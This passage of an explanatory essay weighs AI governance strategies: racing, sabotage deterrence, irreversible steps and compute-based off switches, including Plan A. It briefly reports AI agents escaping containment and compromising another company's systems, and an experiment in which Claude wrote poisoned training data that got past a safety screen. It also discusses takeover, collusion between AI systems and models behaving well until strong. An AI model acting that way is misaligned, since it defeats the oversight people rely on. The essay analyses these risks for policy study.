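- people could misuse an aligned one to seize power;
- a state could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI;
- many smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse;
- people could hand over power to obedient AI bit by bit.

Solving the alignment problem removes only the first.

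Suppose there are four independent risks of 10% each. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If alignment research removes one completely, the total falls only to about 27%. The same work reduces the total much more if misalignment is the largest danger. With a 30% risk of an AI takeover and three other risks of 3% each, solving alignment would cut the total from about 36% to 9%. So the argument is strongest for people who already think the other dangers are large.

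The risks may not be independent either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that aligned AI could help with the other four risks, and that a low risk of takeover might mean a higher risk of misuse. But many of the remedies are social, such as new laws or an agreement that makes preventive war less tempting, and faster AI research won't bring those about much sooner.

### Slowing down alone

Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example of why a state might race anyway. In it, America is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and then either China will dominate or everyone will lose control. America considers Chinese domination and loss of control equally bad, so it takes the smaller risk and builds.

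The answer changes if extinction is three times as bad as domination and China would also lose control 10% of the time. Building then has an expected loss of 0.30, against 0.24 for holding back, so America should hold back. But if China would lose control more than a quarter of the time, building has the lower expected loss. The case for racing therefore depends a good deal on whether China is less careful than America.

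People have disagreed before about how to weigh such outcomes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contrasts the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" with the caution of the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The 10% risk in the example is more than 30,000 times higher than Compton's limit.

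Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how their objections change the choice with a set of payoffs. The numbers matter only for their order.

| What the two states do | Payoff on the racing view | Payoff after their objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

On the racing view, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's changes turn it into a trust game like the one Roussel and colleagues describe. But racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They also raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because they expect cooperation to bring further benefits. Without that increase, a state whose rival held back would be indifferent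 between racing and restraint. Their case is therefore much stronger if the two sides can cooperate.

### Whether a bid for dominance would start a war

Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that the reasons for racing are also reasons to expect an attack. If superintelligence would let America disarm China, China has reason to stop America from building it. China might strike data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. In one war game about such a race, the players who were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

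They see three ways for America to avoid this. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing, and America wouldn't need to race either. America might hide its project, but a project that size would be hard to conceal from spies and satellites. Or China might hold off because it thinks it can still win, but then the race would be very close, and America wouldn't have the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work.

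Spying creates a similar problem. America can't keep a large lead if China can steal its research. But if better security makes theft impossible, China loses a peaceful way to catch up, and an attack becomes more tempting.

The argument is good, but its list of three leaves out a rival that understands the danger and still doesn't dare to attack. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did, and attacking a country that already has nuclear weapons is far riskier. A race therefore doesn't automatically lead to preventive war, though Rendall and colleagues point out that America risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between America and China.

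Suppose that America's project in the earlier example also carried a 15% chance of provoking a war as bad as losing control. The total risk of building would rise from 10% to 23.5%, so holding back, with a 20% risk, would become the better choice.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think this danger can serve as a deterrent. They expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence, because they would be in danger whether or not the rival could control it. If every state knows this, none will try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

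The attacks would escalate in steps. A state would start by spying, and might then secretly corrupt a rival's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with malware. The next steps would be bombing the data centre and then threatening targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical. Burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

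They therefore reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because each side would suspect the other of secret work. They still want countries to compete by making their own chips and adopting AI in their armed forces. To keep the standoff stable, governments would make clear how they would respond to specific actions, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

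*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that such a standoff may be the default, but adds that each side must be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it. It cites as precedents the cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. In each case the saboteurs were much stronger than their target or already at war with it, so these precedents are weak evidence of how China and America would behave toward each other.

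The threat may also be too vague to deter anyone. No event as recognisable as a missile launch marks the point when training a better model becomes a bid for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a state could bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there. Deterrence also fails if a leader doesn't realise that the other side is serious. As security improves, secret sabotage may stop working, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. They also note that states have carried out few highly damaging cyberattacks, even in wartime.

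Deterrence would probably be temporary, because once better algorithms and chips allow developers to train advanced AI without giant data centres, there will be much less to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because it could allow more time for safety research and negotiation, and because they can't tell whether a standoff or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

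### Where the two sides agree

Aschenbrenner and his critics agree that a close race between hostile states is one of the worst situations to be in, and that permanent authoritarian rule would be a disaster. Katzke and Futerman would prefer a world dominated by a democratic America to one dominated by China or Russia, but they doubt that America would stay democratic if the few people in charge of a superintelligence had a decisive advantage over the rest of the country.

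Neither side of this debate trusts promises alone. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would collapse because a state could gain too much by breaking it, while Katzke and Futerman want inspections good enough to reveal cheating early. They disagree about whether anyone can make such inspections work before one state gets close to superintelligence. Until that is settled, governments can pay for research on inspections without giving up any of their lead.

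## The case that some steps are taken too soon to be undone

A transition can move slowly and still go wrong if someone takes a permanent step too early. A government might stay out of any race, spend heavily on safety, and then give up something that no later government can get back. The people most worried about this want to identify the few irreversible decisions and delay them until they know more.

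The reasoning comes from environmental economics. Suppose the owner of a forest can either preserve it or clear it for crops. The owner can preserve it this year and still clear it next year, but can't bring it back once it is cleared. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, shows that a simple comparison of expected benefits undervalues preservation if the owner may soon learn what the forest is worth. The comparison leaves out the option value, which is the gain from being able to wait and decide with better information. Option value exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and waiting would provide useful information.

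### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a new model with a 30% chance of being dangerous. A year of public use brings a benefit of 10 if the model is harmless and a loss of 20 if it is dangerous, so on average a year of use is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

The developer is planning for two years. If it publishes the weights, people will use the model in both years even if it proves dangerous, so publication is worth 2. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can shut the service down. The first year is again worth 1. By the end of that year the developer knows whether the model is dangerous and continues only if it is harmless, so the second year is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, bringing the total to 8. A year of use has the same benefits and dangers either way, so the difference of 6 comes entirely from being able to stop.

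The developer could also keep the model private for a year, test it, and publish only if it is harmless. That is worth 7, but only if private tests reveal the danger. As Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who introduced the idea, assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone acted. The answer changes a good deal without that assumption:

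| | Time alone reveals the danger | Only use reveals it | Nothing reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, for good | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Offer it now, with a way to stop | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 7 | 1 | 1 |

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) studies the case in the middle column. If only use reveals the harm and people can reverse their adoption of AI, they should often adopt it faster, because they will discover any harm sooner. With the numbers above, a reversible release is worth trying if the chance of danger is below one half, while an irreversible one is worth trying only if the chance is below one third.

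For irreversible adoption, Gans finds that the best course may be to go partway. Let x be the scale of use in the first year, from 0 to 1, and suppose the chance of noticing a danger that year is also x. The developer can't reduce the scale later, but it expands to full scale only if it has noticed nothing wrong. In the example, the two years are then worth

1 + 7x − 6x²,

which is highest when x is about 0.58, where it comes to about 3. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also favour gradual adoption, using a model in which people learn about the risks over time. They find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly.

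Opponents of AI regulation use the same reasoning. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, treats holding off on new AI laws as an option worth keeping, because early rules for a young market may be wrong. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating in the short term while they build their capacity to act. Option value therefore favours the side that can show that the other's step is harder to reverse. That is usually easier to show for a technology than for a law, because legislatures can repeal laws, though slowly.

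### Open weights

A developer can test a model on a few hundred users and then on a few thousand, but it can't publish the model's weights gradually. Once other people have copies, they can remove the safeguards, and if the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can't remove it from those copies.

Dependence on open weights is a separate problem. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, use the models because they work well, cost little and are easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models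 from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

Depending on a model is easier to reverse than publishing its weights, because a company can switch to another model if it is willing to pay. A company that has downloaded the weights at least knows that its supplier can't cut it off. Switching costs more as engineers build more software around the model. Politicians who want restrictions have warned that it could take years, but it's hard to say how long a typical company would need.

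The permanence of publishing any one model may also matter less than it seems, because models go out of date quickly. A model that could break into most computer systems this year may be fairly harmless once defenders have better ones. But going out of date doesn't prevent someone from using the model in the meantime to help make a biological weapon.

Keeping weights closed can remove options too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns that if only a small group has access to superintelligent advice, that group may be difficult to hold accountable. Open weights would make the advice widely available. A developer that waits can usually publish later, so waiting is still the more cautious choice, unless the delay makes the developer so powerful that nobody else has any say in the decision.

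### AI research done by AI

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Developers hand over this kind of research one task at a time and could in principle take it back at any point.

The longer a developer relies on AI for engineering work, the harder it becomes to go back. Engineers who mostly review AI's work get less practice at doing the work themselves, and a developer that went back to human speed would fall behind its rivals. A fault in one model could also spread to its successors if that model helps write their training data or the tests they have to pass.

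Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026). They told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, and they let it practise against the screen. With enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. The experiment shows that a screen can miss such data, but not that models would write it unprompted, because Claude was following instructions.

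Developers can protect themselves by keeping their old models and training records. If they find a fault, they can return to the last generation they trust and start again. Suppose a new generation takes three months. If engineers find a fault after two generations, going back means losing up to six months of progress, which a company might accept. After eight generations it could mean losing two years, and few companies in a close race would give up that much on a suspicion. The engineers would also need to understand the old models well enough to know which one to trust.

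### AI in military decisions

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds, although many people were working at once.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and AI's role in it is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) that Amodei had said that a human makes the final decision and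 that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By November 26 the Pentagon had not released its findings.

The worry about irreversibility holds even if the software worked perfectly and the fault lay entirely in old data. A military that strikes a thousand targets in a day must still check a thousand sets of data that day. A diplomatic pledge of human control wouldn't give the person approving a strike more time to think. To go back to slower methods, the military would have to accept fewer strikes or train many more analysts, and its enemy might keep the faster system.

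Armed forces can still change course in peacetime, and public anger about an attack like the one in Minab might push them to. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the norms and laws that governments are now settling on autonomous weapons matter because they could affect how far countries later build up drone armies. Limits on these weapons are much easier for a country to accept before it has reorganised its forces around using them.

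### Legal rights and first claims

Rights and property are hard to take back because the people who hold them usually resist. AI systems with rights might resist more effectively than people, because they can copy themselves. Suppose a country with 100 million voters gave every running copy of an AI system a vote. If one system started with 1,000 copies and doubled them every month, its copies would outnumber the human voters after 17 months and could block repeal of the law.

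In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill points out that corporations already count as legal persons, and that there may soon be economic arguments for giving AI agents similar rights. Governments are unlikely to start by granting AI systems extensive rights, but even limited rights to own property and make contracts could let these systems accumulate wealth that would be difficult to take away.

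Denying rights might be just as hard to undo. Owners could get used to free AI labour and train their systems not to ask for anything, and if some of those systems can suffer, the mistake would be enormous. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think rights could affect safety in both directions, because more freedom would put an AI system in a stronger position to seize power but give it less reason to try. Nobody knows enough to settle these questions, so there is good reason to keep any decision about AI rights reversible.

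First claims to resources may also be hard to undo. Russia used better military technology to increase its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and it remains powerful largely because of that land. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country or company with a temporary lead in AI could do the same in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever captured much of the rest could outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. If other star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, the first to settle them might keep them indefinitely.

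Rules for claiming resources in space may be set soon, even though such claims sound remote. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost 60 years with hardly any changes. MacAskill suggests adding a clause that makes any claim to resources beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. The clause would meet little opposition today, because hardly anyone expects to make such a claim.

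He also proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, which took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

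### How AI could make a decision last

A law or a border lasts only as long as someone enforces it, and in the past nobody has managed that for very long. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and rivals or new inventions upset the old order. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove most of these causes of change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, explains how, using the example of a world power that wants to keep its constitution in force indefinitely:

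1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI authority over military and police robots, which also stop anyone from building robots loyal to something else.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that the working versions, which learn and change, still have the same goals.

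MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Two rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI was bound by it. The treaty might then stay in force even if both countries came to regret it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "lock-in" broadly, to mean that people could no longer reasonably expect many different long-run outcomes, even if the world keeps changing. For example, the moment that determined whether America or China would dominate the world could lock in a great deal, although either country might later change its form of government many times.

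A regime could also gain a permanent hold on power in stages. Suppose a world government can make itself secure for ten years. It could use those years to develop ways of staying in power for another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore be an emergency measure with a ten-year limit, passed before anyone had the means to rule permanently.

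The obvious objection is that no regime in history has lasted like this. MacAskill answers that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always ends up in one slot. The comparison assumes that history will also settle into one state, which is the point in dispute. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post by the writer of an influential series on AI and the long-term future, calls the series's treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* makes the case in much more detail, but nobody can test it.

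The plan also depends on four conditions. The AGI must do what its makers want, so this kind of lock-in requires a solution to the alignment problem. The regime must have no rival able to overthrow it, its leaders must want permanence, and their original instructions must still work in situations nobody foresaw. If each condition had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24%, which is high for an outcome that might never end.

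MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many problems can wait for aligned superintelligence to solve them, but they make an exception for problems that arrive sooner and opportunities that disappear sooner. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the people in office when superintelligence arrives will probably have won their positions well before. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. America and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one side has won, it has no reason to share. Keeping options open therefore sometimes requires acting early, because waiting can also close them permanently.

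### Whether people get a second try

A central worry for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI takeover, is that the first serious AI accident could leave nobody to learn from it. He argues that developers can learn from weaker systems, but must get alignment right on the "first critical try" with AI powerful enough to kill everyone.

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that a try can be critical without being dangerous. The first sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water might be poisoned, but it almost certainly isn't. So Yudkowsky has to show that failure is likely as well as irreversible. People sometimes get very difficult things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising in similar conditions where less is at stake. They can also learn from failures that don't kill everyone,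 including an AI system's failed attempt to take over.

Recent events give this reply some support. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before late August 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Humanity survived these failures, and by August 24 a member of Congress was speaking at an event about how policymakers should respond.

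Carlsmith also doubts that there has to be a single critical try. He connects the idea to the first time AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity, and describes four ways this could happen. One AI system might be able to take over alone, or several might be able to do so together. In the other two, many systems might disempower people without any plan, by each grabbing power either at about the same time or over a longer period.

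He thinks people should try to prevent any single system from taking over alone by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. But resisting one very capable AI system may require others, which could then join forces with it. People might prevent that for a while by stopping the systems from communicating privately. Uncoordinated grabs for power are hardest to survive when they come close together, as they might during a war. If two systems escape six months apart, people may regain control after the first escape before the second happens, but they have far less chance of doing so if the escapes are only days apart.

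Much depends on whether people can learn enough about strong AI systems by studying weak ones. A system that knows it is too weak to take over might behave perfectly until it is strong enough, so years of good behaviour would prove little. Carlsmith regards this as the core of the worry and doesn't try to settle it. One reader of his post was more hopeful and expected that by the time AI systems could coordinate a takeover, people might understand them well enough to know whether they would.

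Another reader thought Carlsmith had put too much weight on AI gaining a decisive advantage. On this view, a critical try is the start of any new process that people are unlikely to stop even if it goes badly, because they can't or won't. Humanity could then lose control despite plenty of warnings and time to learn from them. Lessons also have to reach the people who could use them. For example, nearly nine months after the war with Iran began, the Pentagon still hadn't published what it had learned about the strike on the school in Minab.

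## The case that the ability to stop is being lost

People could recognise the danger of advanced AI in time and decide to halt it, but be unable to. Governments could lose the means to stop or slow AI without anyone intending it, by neglecting those means while they were still easy to maintain.

Until a few years ago, even people who feared AI seldom discussed slowing it down. The researcher Katja Grace asked why in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She pointed out that societies have held back other technologies, such as human cloning, and argued that AI need not be an arms race in which holding back never makes sense. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers whether governments that wanted to restrain AI would still be able to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods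 to cause human extinction.

### What an off switch would include

Barnett's off switch is a set of rules and inspections built around compute. Governments would ban training runs above a certain size. To enforce the ban, they would have to locate the world's AI chips, move any large group of them into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track new chips from the factory to make sure they go only to those data centres. They would also restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade, and each country would let its rivals check that it was complying. People could keep using existing models.

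The limit applies to training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody can prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

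Using an off switch also requires legal authority and a plan. Barnett wants developers to have to report their models' capabilities, their accidents and their stocks of chips, and suggests resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. MIRI's *Summary* of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a scenario in which an AI disaster persuades governments to order a short pause, giving them time to negotiate a longer one. But there may be no such warning. Barnett wants governments to act before AI can automate AI research, which may not leave long, given how quickly Claude's share of Anthropic's research has been growing.

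Chips are easier to check than most things an AI treaty might cover, because they are physical objects and developers can't do without them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising places to start. Inspectors could begin by checking sales records and making site visits. New chips could be designed to work only if they report their location. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes tapping every cable into a data centre and recording a short code computed from the data that passes through. An auditor could later demand the original data and use the code to detect any tampering. If nothing else satisfied a rival, a country could disconnect its chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips had no power, but it would lose all the benefits of using them.

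Most of these verification methods are prototypes, and they would have to withstand attacks by governments. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that checking a developer's total compute use isn't enough. Inspectors also need some idea of what the chips are doing, without seeing trade secrets. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects small mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons to be much harder to verify, but thinks research now could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to the countries that sign them.

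### MIRI's four scenarios

MIRI compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. It judges them by the risks of loss of control, misuse by terrorists and others, war between great powers, and lock-in of a bad regime or bad values.

In the Light-Touch scenario, which MIRI thought was close to the situation in April 2026, governments leave most decisions to the companies. Powerful models spread, misuse gets easier, and nothing prevents a company from building a system it can't control. In the US National Project, America races to superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage. MIRI thinks this could provoke a war or end in dictatorship, and that America wouldn't keep its advantage because the AI would end up with the power. Threat of Sabotage is the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM. MIRI objects that it risks war and that countries might still build dangerous systems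 for commercial reasons.

MIRI prefers the scenario it calls Off Switch and Halt, in which countries work together to build the means to stop advanced AI development, then probably halt it for a long time. Of the four scenarios, only this one directly prevents anyone from building superintelligence before they know how to control it. The monitoring it requires would also make misuse harder, and cooperation between countries would make war less likely. Work on narrow AI for medicine and biology could continue.

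This ranking depends heavily on MIRI's view that extinction is the default outcome. Someone who put the chance of losing control at 5% might worry more about the enforcement system than about the AI. But agreeing to build an off switch is easier than agreeing to use it. A government that sees no need for a halt today could still want to be able to order one, and it can't wait until it is sure a halt is needed, because the inspections and agreements might take years to set up.

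### How better algorithms wear down a limit

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train. The largest runs have probably passed that level already, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, after three years it is 10²⁶ / 3³, or about 4 × 10²⁴, and the limit has to fall by as much to keep blocking the capability.

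Estimates vary widely for how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling. A 2024 study by Ho and others found that it halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about tenfold, using a method that is quite unreliable by its own account. In the latest of these estimates, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, but it covers only how much less compute later models need to match a capability that already exists.

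The difference matters a lot for enforcement. The last column below shows roughly how many Nvidia H100 chips could do the training in a month, at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each. At the start, training would take about 100,000 chips.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Needed after three years | H100 chips, for one month |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,600 |
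| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²³ | 100 |
| 50-fold | 8.0 × 10²⁰ | 1 |

Inspectors might find 3,600 chips in one building. They would have little hope of finding every group of 100.

The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic about a world with a limit in force. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help more as training gets bigger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In one comparison, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. A small secret project would miss much of this benefit, and researchers who couldn't run large experiments would presumably make fewer discoveries.

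But Ho suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data, and a small project can get good data by copying a larger model's outputs. An early copy, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original's capabilities using 3% of the training compute. Nobody has measured how fast efficiency would improve during a pause. A government that set a limit would need to be able to lower it at short notice.

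### Chips, copies and dependence

Barnett lists fifteen ways to lose the ability to stop and rates how hard each is to reverse. He thinks five are almost impossible to undo: better algorithms, new kinds of AI that need far less compute, the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can copy itself and survive without human help. Governments could reverse some of the others, such as the political influence of AI companies or a refusal to admit inspectors, if they wanted to.

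The spread of chips is somewhere in between. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and most of the chips go to very large data centres. But the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, if smugglers take a steady 1% of sales, they will be taking about 16 times as much computing power in three years as they do now. A government that expects a ban might also stockpile chips, or keep inspectors out of its military data centres.

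Hidden data centres needn't be large if developers can link them. In distributed training, many small clusters work on one model over ordinary networks, and each could be too small to require reporting. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent state might evade both.

As society comes to depend on AI, it has more to lose from stopping, even when stopping is technically easy. Companies invest on the assumption that AI will keep improving, armed forces build it into their plans, and some people grow attached to AI companions. The firms that would lose most from a halt also have more money to spend on lobbying each year. Public opinion could shift toward a halt, especially if AI puts many people out of work. Barnett would let people keep using existing systems during a halt, which would prevent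 much of the loss to ordinary users but not to investors.

His list is useful, but it doesn't include an estimate of how close governments are to losing control of the chips. He admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should take the steps with smaller downsides now: find existing chips, keep the number of factories small, fund monitoring research and exchange information with rivals. He also advises discouraging small buyers from owning chips and having them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would make chips easier to find, but it has a larger downside because it would give those companies more control over who can use AI.

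### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for using an off switch is *AI 2040*, usually known as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which America and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course and calls it the least bad plan it knows of.

In the story, an American president elected in 2028 offers China a deal that neither side can easily cheat on. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how it works:

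1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, so that factories sell only to licensed customers.
2. They use sales records and the huge power demands of data centres to find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips.
3. They move those chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing.
4. They raise a shared ceiling on AI capability together, then pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts.
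5. They keep those systems under heavy guard and use them for years of alignment research before anyone builds superintelligence.

Kokotajlo described his plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Developers would have to publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could spot dangerous work and other companies and countries could catch up. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single world regulator. He estimated that the first verification equipment would cost under $10 billion.

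The proposal makes the deal temporary, on the expectation that such agreements fail. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. The proposal also calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to become a serious threat, so the two countries should finish before then.

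That missing share is substantial in absolute terms. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* noted that its median estimate for a secret Chinese project was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, the same size as the largest known data centre in November 2026. One of the authors replied that the estimate didn't yet account for the chance of detection.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even under such a plan, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%. He worries most that regulators would approve something dangerous by mistake.

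*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi, collects the early criticism. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the premise implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Nate Soares of MIRI called the plan the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but doubted it would work as written. He expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and hopes that trying Plan A would persuade leaders to shut everything down instead. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, objects to the story's economics, in which output roughly doubles every year. The plan could still work with much slower growth, but there would be less money to compensate people for lost jobs and less to offer countries that join.

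### Stored-up progress

A pause on training doesn't stop factories from making chips, so if the pause collapses, developers can suddenly use all the chips that have built up. Even if spending on chips stayed flat, five more years of price improvements at the recent rate would let each dollar buy about seven times as much computing power.

Plan A has an extreme version of this problem, because it holds back algorithms while the stock of chips keeps growing. Tom Davidson calls this stock "dry tinder" in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, 2026). Under the plan, there is about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much in 2040. By the plan's estimate, every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year with 2030's compute would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (5²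 = 25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times as fast). Developers would also have a store of published techniques that the deal had forbidden them to use.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, the deal could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

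Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country puts its new data centres where the other can destroy them without bombing either country's homeland. America might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. The chips would also need a regular code from the rival to keep working. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose the computing power they had built since it began.

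Davidson doubts that either would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects retaliation, but here the country striking first would be the one punishing a cheat, so fear of retaliation would discourage it from enforcing the deal. If America broke the deal, China could destroy American data centres only by sacrificing its own. Because America had more chips before the deal, this would cut China's computing power from about half of America's to a tenth. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy, and hesitating for a few days might be too long.

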